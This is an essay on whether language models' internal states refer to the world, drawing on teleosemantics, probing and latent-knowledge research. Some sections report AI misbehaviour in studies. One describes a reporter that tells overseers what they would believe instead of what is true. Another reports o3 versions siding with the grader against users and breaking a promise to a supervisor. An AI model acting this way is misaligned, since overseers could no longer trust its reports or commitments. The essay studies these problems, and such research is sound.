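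Language models resemble this animal more than the bacteria. A latitude state could help predict words about crops, seasons, daylight and coordinates in several languages. Passages on these topics share no particular wording, but they all depend on where a place is. "Co-occurrence statistics" is too broad to be a rival explanation, because it covers every regularity in the text, including those that exist because of latitude. A better rival would be a specific pattern of words that explains the state's usefulness equally well.

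This defence is limited because the same passages also depend on what their writers believed about the place. A place's latitude and the writers' beliefs about it usually agree, so separating the two requires tests in which they differ. This problem doesn't arise for the frog, because whether it gets fed depends on a fly being there and not on what other frogs believe.

Othello-GPT also avoids the problem, but only because the moves and the rules determine every fact about its board, so it doesn't help much with cities.

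### What raters select for

Williams thinks fine-tuning on human judgements is different, because raters reject bad answers for what the answers mean. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts that fine-tuning changes what the states represent, but holds that it redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. The formula for preference tuning contains the model's probabilities and the rater's choice but no term for the facts, so a rater who sincerely prefers a false answer trains the model as effectively as one who prefers a true answer.

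Cojocariu argues that the model's connection to the world comes from the raters. When a frog's cells misfire, the frog itself goes hungry, so the animal that has the state also bears the consequences. In fine-tuning, the rater is in contact with the world, and the model receives only a score for a piece of text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a borrowed connection may still be a real one. They separate the question of how a state came to have meaning from the question of whether it has meaning without an interpreter. For example, a handler trains a sniffer dog by hiding explosives in a suitcase and giving the dog a treat when it sits beside that suitcase. Explosives don't matter to the dog's survival, and the handler alone decides when it gets a treat. Yet after training, the dog's response is about explosives, or at least their smell, and the response is wrong if the dog sits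 beside a bag of cheese.

The example works because the handler knows which suitcase contains the explosives. If handlers guessed, they would train the dog to match their guesses. So the case for reference is good where raters look up the answer and poor where they rely on a common impression. A single chatbot may have been fine-tuned both ways, on different topics. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something similar when they limit their claim to domains where fine-tuning emphasized accuracy.

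In 2024, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that models are already impressive before fine-tuning, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure decided whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states refer is a separate question from how impressive it is. Biology offers some support, because recent selection can change an old function. Penguins' flippers, for example, are no longer for flying, though they descend from wings that were.

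However, fine-tuning can give a new function only to states that affect the answers people judge. If nobody rates an answer that depends on latitude, the latitude state keeps whatever function it got from training on prediction. So a chatbot's general training in accuracy is not enough to show that any particular state refers.

### Answers that a program checks

Some training replaces the rater with a program. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and coding problems. It rewarded the model when its final answer matched a stored solution or its code passed tests. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write proofs in the formal language Lean, and a program checked whether each proof was valid.

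DeepSeek's method has the model try the same problem several times and compares the scores:

adjusted score = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and correct attempts score 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

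A program that checks only a model's final answer can accept bad reasoning. For example, a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The program checks neither that step nor the model's activations. A proof checker checks every step of the proof, but it doesn't examine the activations either.

| Type of training | What the score depends on | When it can reward something wrong |
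|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The next token in a document | The document is wrong |
| Human preference | The rater's choice | The rater is wrong |
| Check of the final answer | A match with a stored solution | The solution is wrong, or bad steps lead to a right answer |
| Proof check | Whether each step follows the rules | The formal statement doesn't express the intended problem |

Like training, evolution doesn't inspect internal states. Nothing checked whether a frog's cells fired when a fly was present, only whether the frog ate. An internal state can acquire a function because it regularly contributes to a result that something else tests. For example, simplifying a fraction by crossing out a digit shared by the numerator and denominator works for only four proper fractions with two-digit numbers, apart from trivial ones such as 10/20. Training on many problems will therefore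 weaken this trick and strengthen states that help with fractions in general.

Cojocariu's objection is much weaker here, because the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of whether the proof is correct. People wrote the checker and chose the problems, but a checker that works correctly gives the same result whatever they believe about a particular proof.

The causal premise is hard to apply to primality, because the number 17 doesn't cause anything and is prime in all circumstances. By Dretske's definition, every state of every object indicates that 17 is prime, since the probability that it is prime is 1 whatever else happens. So the premise has to be about variation across inputs. A state carries information about primality if it takes one value when the model reads 17 or 19 and another when it reads 18 or 20.

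The disjunction problem recurs when code is judged by whether it passes tests. If none of the test lists contains a repeated number, a sorting program that deletes repeats will pass every test. Training then selects equally for states that help to sort correctly and states that help to sort while deleting repeats. It would favour one over the other only if a test included a repeated number.

### Cameras and robot bodies

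Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model doesn't need them if it can meet both conditions after training only on text. Adding a camera or an arm gives a model a source of input or a way to act, but doesn't by itself give it a history in which success depended on the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions. They doubt that its states refer, because its training had no standard of success beyond a correct match. In SayCan, another of their examples, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. They contrast these examples with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training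 links images and language to actions. Some of these newer systems' states persist because they help the system choose movements that work.

The conclusion about robots follows from the theory, but the treatment of CLIP seems uneven. If it is efficient for a text model to track the facts behind many sentences, it should be efficient for CLIP to track the dogs behind many photographs and captions. Either the argument from prediction extends to CLIP, or it is weaker for text than Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest.

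### Identical models with different histories

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of a person. This Swampman would talk and act like the original but have no history of evolution or learning. Landau and Keren discuss him as a challenge to teleosemantics, which seems to imply that his thoughts would not be about anything.

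Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise hold that if a language model's random starting weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, its states would not refer, because no process would have made some of its outputs successes and others failures. They also consider a model trained only on next-token prediction that by luck ends up with the weights of a fine-tuned chatbot. They think its states have whatever content next-token prediction can give them, but not the content that the chatbot's states got from fine-tuning.

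These coincidences will never happen, but *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) describes one that could. Suppose a model already gives the preferred answers, so fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The files from before and after are identical, yet on a theory that requires fine-tuning for reference, only the fine-tuned model's states refer. Engineers constantly copy models, back them up and develop them in separate directions. Søgaard finds it absurd that some copies would have semantic understanding and others lack it because of how they were copied.

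An ordinary copy of a model can inherit the original's functions, because training the original produced the values of the copy's weights. A newborn frog similarly inherits the function of its eyes before it has caught anything. The difficulty is limited to copies made before a training stage that changed nothing.

Even when fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged, the later file has been through a process that the earlier one hasn't. Biologists recognize that selection can maintain a trait by removing harmful mutations, even after every member of a species has the trait. Fine-tuning could count as this kind of maintenance, because it would have changed the weights if other values had done better. And if prediction had already given the states their content, the states in both files could have the same content.

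A defender of teleosemantics may also accept that identical model files can differ in what their states refer to, because their histories differ. A perfect forgery and a real banknote can be physically identical, although only one came from the central bank. On this view, facts about reference don't help predict what a model will do, since identical files respond identically to every prompt. These facts can still explain why the model has the state and which of its outputs are errors.

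Papineau answered the Swampman objection by presenting teleosemantics as a discovery about what beliefs are, like the discovery that water is H₂O, rather than an analysis of what people mean by "belief". People can imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes like water, but this is no evidence against the chemistry, and intuitions about an imaginary duplicate likewise count for little. This reply defends teleosemantics as a theory of human and animal minds, but it is weaker against Søgaard, because duplicate models exist and the dispute is about how far a theory designed for animals applies to them.

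According to Landau and Keren, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that even brief fine-tuning would start to give content to the states of the model with lucky weights.

Abram Demski, who ties a symbol's meaning to optimization, suggests another option by distinguishing historical from structural optimization. Historical optimization depends on the process that produced a thing, while structural optimization depends on how the thing is organized now. If structure is enough to give a symbol meaning, Swampman's thoughts refer from the moment the lightning strikes, and identical models never differ in what they refer to.

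The structural option removes the oddity but also loses much of what history contributed. The present structure of the frog's eye suits it to detecting anything small, dark and moving, including both flies and pellets, so the pellet counts as an error only because of the frog's past.

### Evidence from the training process

According to teleosemantics, the content of a state in an AI system depends partly on how the system was trained. Engineers can record that training in far more detail than biologists can reconstruct the evolution of the frog. To decide between proposed contents, researchers would need to find examples on which they differ and measure how training affected the state on those examples.

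Take the suggestion that the latitude state is really about warmth. Most training documents can't decide between the two, because places near the equator are usually hot. Quito can help, since it lies almost on the equator but is cool because of its altitude. If documents about Quito and other highland cities mostly push the state towards the value for the equator, training selected for latitude. If they push it towards the value for cool places, training selected for warmth. For each of these documents, researchers could calculate

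difference = push towards the latitude value − push towards the warmth value

and add up the results. Rofin and colleagues already measured something close to this in small models, though it would cost too much in large ones.

An easier test is to change the training data and see whether the state still forms. Researchers could train one network on text that never mentions weather and another on text that never mentions coordinates or daylight. If the state appears in the first network but not the second, it can't have formed because it helps predict weather. For fine-tuning, one group of raters could check each answer in a reference work while another group judged from memory. For code, researchers could add tests with repeated numbers. Each of these changes alters what training rewards, which a probe or intervention on a finished model can't do.

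When two facts always varied together in the training data, as latitude and the length of the day in June do, records of training can't show which one the state was selected to carry. A teleosemanticist then has to look at what other components use the state for, or accept that its content is less precise than the word "latitude".

Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states don't match human concepts at all. Training rewards whatever helps with prediction, which might be a mixture of latitude, wealth and the language in which people usually write about a place. A state with that content could represent the mixture accurately even if every probe for latitude recorded an error.

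## Telling a fact from what people believe about it

An internal state that tracks cities' latitudes and one that tracks people's beliefs about those latitudes have the same value for most cities. They differ for Rome, which many people place further south than New York although it is about a degree further north. When training relies on people's judgements, it penalizes the state that tracks the facts in such cases.

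Suppose raters label 1,000 statements as true or false and get 40 of them wrong. A state that follows the facts agrees with 960 of the labels, while a state that follows the raters' beliefs agrees with all 1,000. A model that relied on the first state could do no better than give the factually correct label a probability of 0.96 each time. Its average loss would be

−(0.96 × log 0.96 + 0.04 × log 0.04) ≈ 0.17

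Training on these labels favours the second state, because it could bring the loss almost to zero. Testing against the same labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the second state would score 100% and the state that follows the facts would score 96%.

This calculation assumes that the raters' mistakes come from their beliefs. If 10 of the 40 mistakes were slips, such as a click on the wrong button, nothing in the statements would predict them, and a state that followed the raters' beliefs would agree with only 990 labels. If all 40 were slips, the raters' beliefs would match the facts and the two states would be the same. The risk therefore comes from misconceptions that raters share, which a model can learn.

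Tracking both the facts and people's beliefs about them helps a model predict the next token. If a story describes a captain who is sure that a channel is deep, his belief predicts which order he will give, and the real depth predicts whether the ship runs aground. A model may well have a separate internal state for each. If so, it matters which one later training strengthens and which one a probe reads.

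### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage, and the system learns to choose actions whose results look good to them. But some actions could let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the footage would still look good.

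To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some form have inferred the trick. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the correct answers for cases simple enough for them to judge. At least two very different reporters would fit those answers:

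- The direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and reports that.

If a thief carries the diamond off in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief first sets up a flawless fake image, the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is there. People can't label such cases correctly, so the training data contains no case that favours the direct translator. Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, as with the 40 statements.

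One proposed remedy is to have a trusted person operate the system, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks those and finds nothing wrong. The operator labels the result "tampering", which penalizes any reporter that copies the observer's conclusion.

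Christiano and colleagues answer with a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses. It draws the best conclusion anyone could draw with human concepts, so it matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when the system exploits something no human understands, such as an unknown fact about how transistors behave. With better labels, the two reporters differ in fewer cases, but those are the cases people are least able to check.

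The report also describes counterexamples to penalizing reporters for being complex or slow, though it leaves open whether a penalty on computation could work with the right data. It rejects a strategy as soon as one conceivable case defeats it. The counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, but they give no evidence of how often it would.

### Two labels that agree during fitting

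Probes have the same problem on a small scale. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) describes a game in which a prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally that value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing this way until it answered falsely on every test trial with a rival.

On trials with an ally, the secret value and the expected answer are the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be reading either. On trials with a rival, they are opposites. Jayabahu scored probes by how often they ranked a random trial with the value 1 above a random trial with the value 0, so guessing would score 0.5. On rival trials, the probe fitted to ally trials scored 0.006 for the secret value and therefore 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the expected answer, because the labels are reversed.

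Someone who took this for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the secret value, so the information was still there. In another test, with a version of Llama, two probes were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A probe's performance on cases where two labels agree doesn't show which label it will match when they differ.

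The second Gemma probe had about twice as many examples as the first, so the separation of the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a value copied from the prompt rather than one the model inferred. More seriously, this solution requires correct labels for cases where the two candidates differ. Jayabahu had those labels because he designed the game, but with human misconceptions, raters get those cases wrong.

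### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Is Rome further north than New York? Yes" and the same question with "No". A probe reads the model's activation for each and gives a probability that it is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The method looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

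loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second is small when the probe confidently rejects one of the answers. Without the second term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have a perfect score.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
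| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the method can separate the answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Researchers have to determine that afterwards.

Burns and colleagues expected few features in a language model other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions Italy, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe ignores whether the answers are true.

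In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had raised the related worry that being commonly believed can satisfy the same conditions as being true. If 90% of people would answer "No" to the question about Rome, a probe that tracked this would give p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9, for a loss of only 0.01, whether the popular answer was a fact or a misconception.

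A fair reply to the proof is that a linear probe can't compute arbitrary properties, since it can only read directions that already exist in the activations. But the method then depends on which directions are most prominent. Before fitting the probe, it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" statement's activation, and does the same for the "No" statements. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that this removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is the wording of the answer. The method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues found cases where it was something else, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed with the answer.

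### Stated opinions and mistaken annotators

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on less artificial data. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only from an easier task. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, accuracy changed by less than 5 points when one solution, chosen at random, had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 points when it had a different tense. This fits the view that the methods find whatever stands out most to the model, since an opinion stands out more than a change of tense.

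Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website, chosen so that a statement's political leaning didn't predict its accuracy. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. All but one family of methods still produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched their accuracy.

The methods also gave confident scores to claims where there was no fact to find. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. Several methods ranked correct solutions well above incorrect ones, but for every method, scores for the political claims varied about as much as scores for the maths, so a confident score did not show that a method had found a fact.

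Search without labels remains attractive because human labels can be much worse. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which five annotators labeled only 60% of 100 test examples correctly, although their labels were perfectly consistent with one another. On 48 examples meant for prompting a model, they were right 53.8% of the time. Pretrained models could do far better, but prompting them with the annotators' labels didn't bring out their full ability. Labels can be fully consistent and still be wrong nearly half the time, which is further reason not to treat consistency as a sign of truth.

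The same researchers designed a task that defeats their method, which searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. They arbitrarily decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The search failed because this rule has nothing to do with what the model has learned about good poems. A search without labels can thus recover a concept that the model already has, even where annotators are unreliable. If the model has concepts of both truth and common opinion, choosing between them requires something other than the search.

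### Abandoned beliefs

People once believed many things that we now know are false, so researchers can use history to separate truth from belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They wrote another 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a probe that tracks truth should treat them alike.

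Researchers fitted truth probes to 800 true and 800 false statements, scaling the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play characters with false beliefs. In tests of identity, 98.4% of the model's answers fitted the character it was playing. Yet the scores of the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. When challenged, the model stood by the false beliefs only 14.2% of the time.

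This is good evidence that the probe does not simply follow what the model is saying. It also doesn't simply follow past belief, because falsehoods the character would have believed scored close to those the character would have rejected. But nearly everyone who writes about the aether today says it doesn't exist, so the experiment doesn't separate truth from what people believe now.

Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a probe to distinguish the two sets of false statements. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. However, two random directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, so the result shows that the two directions are different, but not that the truth direction is free of information about what people believe.

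Another kind of fine-tuning moved the truth scores much further. Training a model on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. In a Llama model trained like this, the scores of statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true. The model defended false statements 56% of the time when challenged, although the training had given it no new evidence about history. These scores can't show whether the probed state represents truth and the training made it inaccurate, or whether it tracks which claims the model is disposed to assert.

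### Fiction

Fiction provides statements that many people have written but that are not true. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements from known fiction (for example, that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean) with statements about invented names (for example, that Norminsk is in Jamoates). They classed both kinds as neither true nor false.

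In one experiment, researchers gave 21 models a prompt that presented 100 fictional or invented statements as true, then asked whether an ordinary true statement was true, false or neither. They counted how often a model stopped calling a statement true after having called it true without the prompt. In many conditions, this happened more than half the time. They also refitted probes with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, and counted how many true statements the new probe rejected. In general, the invented statements led to more rejections of true statements than the familiar fiction did, especially in the prompting experiment. Since neither kind is true, the difference suggests that these judgements depend partly on how familiar a claim is.

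Statements of this kind also cause trouble for contrast-consistent search, which assumes that one of the two answers must be true. If a probe correctly gave both "Norminsk is in Jamoates" and its denial a probability of 0, the first term of the loss would be 1 and the second 0, so the method would penalize a correct result. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) studied 16 models and found a third kind of signal, distinct from those for true and false. It also reports that common probing methods don't find a direction for truth that transfers reliably between datasets, which is a reason for caution about any single probe in these experiments.

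### Siding with the grader

Fine-tuning on judgements can also change which judgements a model tries to satisfy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. An automatic grader scored the model's work during the run, which did not include safety training.

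A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its users act alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, and in the other set the preferences were swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. If a is the rate of single quotation marks in the first copy and b the rate in the second, then

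gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The gap between grader and users, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest version to the latest. It also grew when the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or against European law. For pairs without the grader, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

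The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
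|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The evidence comes from a single run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have had side effects. But Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as later versions simply absorbing the documents better, and none accounted for the results. The study is therefore good evidence that rewarding a model according to a grader's verdicts can strengthen its tendency to act on those verdicts, even against the wishes of the people the grader was supposed to serve.

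The experiments are much weaker evidence about what the model's internal states represent, because they measured behaviour, and a preference for single quotation marks is not a fact that the model could get right or wrong. If anything, the results suggest that the model distinguishes what the grader wants from what the leadership wants, because it would need information about both to side with the grader against the leadership. Similarly, a model trained by mistaken raters might still track Rome's latitude correctly while giving the answer that the raters expect. Fine-tuning could leave the model's states as they are and change which of them controls the answer, although some writers hold that it redirects those states from the world towards human beliefs.

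### Whether a representation must be able to err

The state that matches all 1,000 labels makes 40 errors if it represents whether the statements are true, and none if it represents what raters believe. Philosophers disagree about whether a test for representation should require that a state can be wrong about what it represents.

Harding requires that a representation can be wrong, so that misrepresentation can explain a system's failures. Cameron Yetman argues in *Representation in large language models* that errors in a representation don't correspond to failures in behaviour. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto who always holds it upside down will get lost. Someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well if they stay on them. Success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation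 that can't be mistaken, since nobody can know something false.

Yetman's examples show that misrepresentation is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure, but they don't rule out that it sometimes helps explain one. A driver who leaves the highway using the second map and hits a dead end does so partly because the map is wrong. The example of knowledge isn't decisive either, because a belief that counts as knowledge could have been false if the facts had been different.

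Yetman's own conditions are that a state carries information about something, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. The state that follows the raters' beliefs could meet all four conditions with respect to either truth or the raters' beliefs. If half the statements are true and the mistakes are evenly spread, the state carries 0.76 of the possible 1 bit of information about whether a statement is true, and a model that uses it will be right 96% of the time. Yetman doesn't see this as a problem, because the conditions are meant to identify representations, and Yetman takes no position in the paper on whether language models represent the world or only text. But the conditions are not enough to tell whether the state is about truth or the raters' beliefs.

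Harding's criterion doesn't supply the answer by itself, because we have to decide what the state is about before we can say which of its values are errors. Theories of content make that decision in different ways. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for Dretske, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period, and it can be wrong only afterwards. He held that a state carries information about a fact only if it makes that fact certain. When our state has the value "true", the raters have certainly called the statement true, but there is a small chance that the statement is false. By this standard, the state represents the raters' beliefs and has made no errors so far. Someone who thinks the raters' job was to identify true statements could reply that the state has the function of tracking truth and performs it imperfectly.

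The criterion is still useful as a demand on researchers. Anyone who claims that a state is about a fact should say in advance which of its values would be errors, then look for cases where the state takes those values.

### Cases where fact, belief and judgement differ

A decisive test would need cases in which the fact, the majority's belief and the raters' judgement all differ. No single true-or-false statement can provide this, because with only two possible values, at least two of the three must agree. A set of statements can do it, provided each pair of candidates differs somewhere in the set:

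| Kind of true statement | Fact | Majority belief | Raters' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people get it wrong, but the raters looked it up | True | False | True |
| Most people get it wrong, and so did the raters | True | False | False |
| Most people get it right, but the raters' guide has an error | True | True | False |

A state that follows the facts would have the value for "true" in all three rows. A state that follows majority belief would have that value only in the third row, and a state that follows the raters would have it only in the first. The set would also need false statements with the same patterns, so that a state that always has the value for "true" couldn't be mistaken for one that follows the facts.

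For a quantity, the true value, the value most people believe, and the value in the raters' guide can all differ. Rome's latitude is 41.9 degrees north. Suppose most people would put it at 37, and researchers fine-tune the model with raters whose guide lists 45. For the test to work, the mistakes across many cities would have to go in both directions and vary in size. If people placed every city exactly five degrees too far south, a linear probe could turn their beliefs into the true latitudes by adding a constant, so the test could not distinguish the two.

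Researchers could then fit three probes to the same activations, one for each set of values, and measure how much each predicts beyond the other two. The model may well contain all three kinds of information, so they would also have to change each kind separately and see which change alters the answer. They could repeat these tests on the model before and after fine-tuning. If the raters' errors had changed the state itself, its value for Rome would move from 41.9 towards 45. If they had only changed which state controls the answer, the model's answer would change to 45 while the original state stayed at 41.9.

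## Reference through matching structure and through other speakers

A language model's latitude state has its highest value for Oslo, a lower one for Rome and a still lower one for Nairobi, which matches the cities' order from north to south. Some philosophers think this kind of match can help make the state about latitude. Others think a model's word "Oslo" is about Oslo because the people who wrote its training text used the word to refer to the city. A third group denies that anything a language model produces refers to the world.

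Søgaard sorts the published views by the kind of meaning they allow. Inferential meaning consists of relations between pieces of text, such as the fact that "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle". Referential meaning connects text with things in the world. He finds five positions:

- No meaning. Searle, and Bender and Koller, hold that a system trained only on the form of text has syntax and no semantics.
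- Inferential meaning only. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend this view, as do Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*.
- Reference through structure. Søgaard took this position in earlier work.
- Reference through other speakers. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue for this, as do Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*
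- Reference for chatbots only. Patrick Butlin, and Coelho Mollo and Millière in 2023, thought that human feedback supplies a connection that prediction alone does not.

Søgaard suspects that the first two groups mostly agree, since models handle synonyms and implications too well for anyone to deny that models have learned relations among words. He rejects the fifth position because it can give identical model files different meanings. He holds a sixth position, that models refer both through structure and through other speakers. He thinks structure suits colour words and chains of speakers suit proper names.

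### What a match of structure requires

A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things, though the two relations can be of different kinds. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots excite one another strongly, so the strength of connections mirrors nearness in space. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves.

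A match alone proves little, because matches are everywhere. Distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

- Causal sensitivity: later processing responds to the relation among the internal states. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they can't represent anything for it.
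- Success relevance: the system does better at its task when the internal relations match the outside ones more closely. The asteroids fail this condition, since they make no difference to whether the frog eats.

Jack Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. When a model had to name the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to its activation, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model would otherwise have answered "China" tended to favour "Beijing", though adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. Where it worked, the model seemed to use a fixed step from country to capital, which is a relation between activations.

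Success relevance is harder to test, because someone has to say what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to continue text as people would. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. This version of the structural account therefore depends partly on selection, because it needs the model's training history to define success.

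A model trained only on prediction could still use internal structure that matches the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and introduce mistakes, or it might rely only on which words go together. Williams proposes testing this with countries where the real capital differs from the city most associated with the country in text, such as Australia, which writers may well mention alongside Sydney more often than Canberra. Researchers would adjust a layer's activations to match the real capitals more closely, separately adjust them to match the word associations, and compare how much each change improved the model's performance.

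Chen and colleagues' experiment on spatial representations comes closest. When they pushed a city's activation away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. But as Williams points out, they didn't test any rival structure for comparison. They also scored the models on true answers, although the models' training had rewarded only prediction. The spatial arrangement clearly affects these models' answers, but it could still be an arrangement of words that resembles a map.

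### Colours and agreement between models

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three models trained on text colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the resulting activations with a three-dimensional coordinate system for colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. The difficulty, as with the capitals, is that a model that matched only the text would also match the colours, because people tend to write similar things about similar colours.

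Søgaard puts more weight on matches between models that learned separately. Word vectors from English and another language are arranged so similarly that a computer can align them and produce a dictionary without being given any translations. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential meaning. That seems too strong, because "dog" implies "animal" in English just as "Hund" implies "Tier" in German, so we would expect the arrangements to match even if models had learned only inferential meaning.

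Agreement between language and vision models is better evidence, because a network trained only on images can't have learned about dogs from text. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They checked whether items that are close neighbours in one network are also close neighbours in another. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's vectors into another's without matched examples. This supports convergence among text models, but it is weaker evidence that they are converging on a model of reality.

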